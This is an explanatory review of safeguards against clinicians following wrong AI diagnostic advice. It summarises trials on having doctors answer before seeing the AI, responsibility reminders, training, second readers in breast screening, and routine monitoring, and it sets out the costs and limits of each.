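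People who see someone else's answer first tend to stay close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. Requiring clinicians to commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's advice should reduce this effect. Many researchers recommend this safeguard, and it is one of the main suggestions in Zewe's account of the skin experiments.

Having clinicians make their own judgement before they see the AI's is a popular safeguard, but the evidence for it is weaker than its popularity suggests. Xu and colleagues found that the order made no significant difference to the final accuracy of either physicians or the public, though physicians who saw a written explanation first seemed to defer to the AI more. In the Milan study, radiologists who read the mammogram first still changed a correct reading to the AI's wrong one in 61 of 180 cases (34%). Radiologists who saw the wrong advice from the start followed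 it only slightly more often (36%), and that 36% includes mistakes they might have made anyway.

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues randomly assigned 70 US physicians to see a customised GPT-4's analysis of written cases either before or after giving their own answers.

| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians without AI | 75% |
| Physicians who answered first, then saw the AI's analysis | 82% |
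| Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The three-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance. But on final diagnoses and next steps alone, physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored a statistically significant 8.9 points higher than those who answered first. The trial contained no planted errors, and the AI was better than the unaided physicians, so anything that made them rely on it more would tend to raise their scores. The trial therefore provides little evidence on whether answering first protects doctors when the AI is wrong.

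Having doctors answer first can also make the AI's diagnoses less independent. The physicians pasted their answers into the system along with the case, and it had instructions to ignore them in its own analysis. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list contained all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician had answered first, and 3% of the time when the AI had gone first. Designers could avoid this by having the software analyse the case before it receives the doctor's answer, and hide the result until then.

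The extra step takes time. Physicians who answered first spent 688 seconds per case, compared with 631 for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. After the researchers excluded six physicians who hadn't followed the instructions, the gap was 92 seconds and statistically significant. With a 92-second gap, a doctor who used such a system for 20 patients a day would need about half an hour more each day.

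Doctors who have committed to an answer may also be slow to accept good advice, as the German dermatologists were. Answering first probably suits tasks that clinicians already do well and where the main danger is that they stop looking, such as breast screening.

### Telling clinicians who is responsible

Doctors who feel responsible for a decision might check AI advice more carefully. Regulators already tell doctors that they are responsible, but a reminder at the right moment may matter more than a general rule. Liu and Wu (2026) tested this in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* with 96 licensed physicians on a Chinese online platform. Each physician diagnosed ten written cases. After each initial diagnosis, they saw advice from GPT-5.2 and could revise their diagnosis if the two disagreed.

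| What the physicians read about responsibility | Correct final diagnoses |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 59.2% |
| The physician is fully responsible | 59.6% |
| The physician and the AI's developers share responsibility equally | 49.6% |
| Reminders of responsibility when physician and AI disagree | 71.7% |

Reminders at the point of disagreement raised accuracy by 12.5 points compared with no statement (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 20.7). A statement of full responsibility made almost no difference, but with 24 physicians in each group, the trial could have missed an effect of several points in either direction. Accuracy was lower with a statement of shared responsibility, but the difference was not quite statistically significant.

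The reminders may have worked mainly by reducing under-reliance. Physicians who received them agreed with the AI more often and changed more of their answers than those who read nothing. The cases came from a medical licensing exam, on which recent language models do fairly well, so the AI was probably right in most disagreements. The accuracy figures combine cases where the AI's advice was right with cases where it was wrong, so they can't show whether the physicians also rejected more of the AI's mistakes.

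Physicians who shared responsibility also changed more answers, but their final accuracy was 22 points lower than that of physicians who received reminders. The two groups had started with similar accuracy, so the reminders may have helped physicians choose which advice to accept. But a reminder that appears only when the physician and the AI disagree can't help when both make the same mistake. Liu and Wu also warn that physicians may start to ignore reminders that appear too often.

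### Training

In the Pakistan trial described in NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 20 hours of AI training didn't fully protect physicians from wrong advice. Qazi and colleagues required at least 10 hours of training for their 2026 trial, including practice in evaluating a model's output, but the traffic light still improved scores. Hayden and colleagues tested medical students who had just heard a lecture on what AI can and can't do, and some still got worse after using AI.

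Training might still reduce the harm, but none of these studies had an untrained group for comparison. Training 100 doctors for 20 hours each takes 2,000 hours, more than a full-time employee works in a year, so a hospital would want to know that it helps. A trial could measure the effect by training half the doctors before the test and the other half afterwards.

Clinicians may learn more from practice with a particular kind of tool than from a lecture. When Jabbour and colleagues withheld wrong predictions, clinicians who had used decision-support software at work returned to their unaided accuracy, while the others recovered only 3 of the 12 points they had lost. The experienced group was also older and included more physicians, so experience with software may not explain the difference. The Milan researchers recommend teaching radiologists with cases where the AI and a human reader disagreed,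 which would at least show them what the AI's mistakes look like.

### Second readers

A second clinician can catch wrong advice that the first one accepted, as long as they judge the case independently. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, radiologists acting as second readers saw a first opinion from either an AI system or another radiologist. Their odds of overturning a wrong opinion were about twice as high when it came from the AI.

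Despite that extra scepticism, final accuracy was lower when the AI read first, because it wrongly flagged more healthy breasts than the human first readers did. The researchers estimate that in ordinary screening, 20.8% of women would be recalled after an AI first reading and 16.8% after a human one. For every 2,000 women, that would mean 80 more recalls and perhaps one extra cancer found. Both recall rates are many times higher than those in the Swedish and German screening studies. The readers worked on past mammograms from 220 women, 95 of whom had cancer, and may have been more inclined to recall than they would be at work.

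A second reader for every scan would also use up most of the time that AI saves. In Sweden's MASAI trial, AI support cut the number of readings by 44%, so restoring the second reading would add about 88,000 readings for every 100,000 women. At 16 to 30 seconds each, the typical times in the German study, these would take radiologists roughly 400 to 700 hours, not counting any meetings to settle disagreements.

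The MASAI trial used two readers only for mammograms that the software rated as high-risk, and interval cancers did not noticeably rise, so a programme can probably drop the second reader for low-risk ones. This saves time, but if the software wrongly rates a mammogram as low-risk and the only radiologist then reads it too quickly, there is no second reader to catch a missed cancer.

### Monitoring after a tool goes into use

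Monitoring can reveal a pattern of clinicians following wrong AI advice, which the hospital can then correct, but it can't stop a clinician from doing so at the time. To find this pattern, the hospital needs to know the clinician's opinion before and after seeing the advice, and the correct diagnosis, as well as the model's accuracy.

Establishing the right answer in each case takes the most time when measuring over-reliance. Suppose a tool is wrong in 5% of cases and an expert needs ten minutes to review each case. Reviewing 1,000 cases would take about 167 hours and would find about 50 with wrong advice. If clinicians had followed the advice in 15 of those 50, the hospital could conclude only that they follow between 19% and 44% of wrong advice. With an estimate that wide, the hospital might detect a serious problem, but not a gradual change from one year to the next.

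Hospitals can make regular checks less expensive by reviewing mainly the cases where clinicians changed their minds after seeing the AI's advice. This would miss omission errors, because a clinician who never noticed an abnormality has no first opinion to change. Regular checks are still worthwhile because clinicians may become less vigilant over time, as the US government's health research agency, AHRQ, warns. A safeguard that works in a one-hour experiment could become less effective after a year of routine use.

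### From written cases to real patients

The experiments on explanations, confidence cues, withheld predictions and statements of responsibility all used written cases, photographs or past scans, so they cannot show how a busy doctor would respond to a traffic-light cue or reminder in a real clinic.

Some related measures have been used with real patients, mostly in breast screening. The German software's "safety net" shows that asking radiologists to read first is practical at scale, but the study didn't compare it with showing the same alerts from the start. MASAI tested a way of assigning second readers in a randomised trial. In Kenya, Penda Health coached its staff and monitored their responses to alerts, but mainly to get them to act on more alerts.

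Researchers can't ethically plant dangerous errors in real patients' care, so they have to wait for a tool's own mistakes. A trial of a safeguard would need about 360 pieces of wrong advice in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 40% to 30% in how often clinicians follow such advice. If the tool is wrong in 5% of cases, that means about 7,100 patients per group, each with a reliable diagnosis. Breast screening programmes are probably the easiest place to run such a trial, because they have far more patients than this and many already record each reader's opinion and later cancers.
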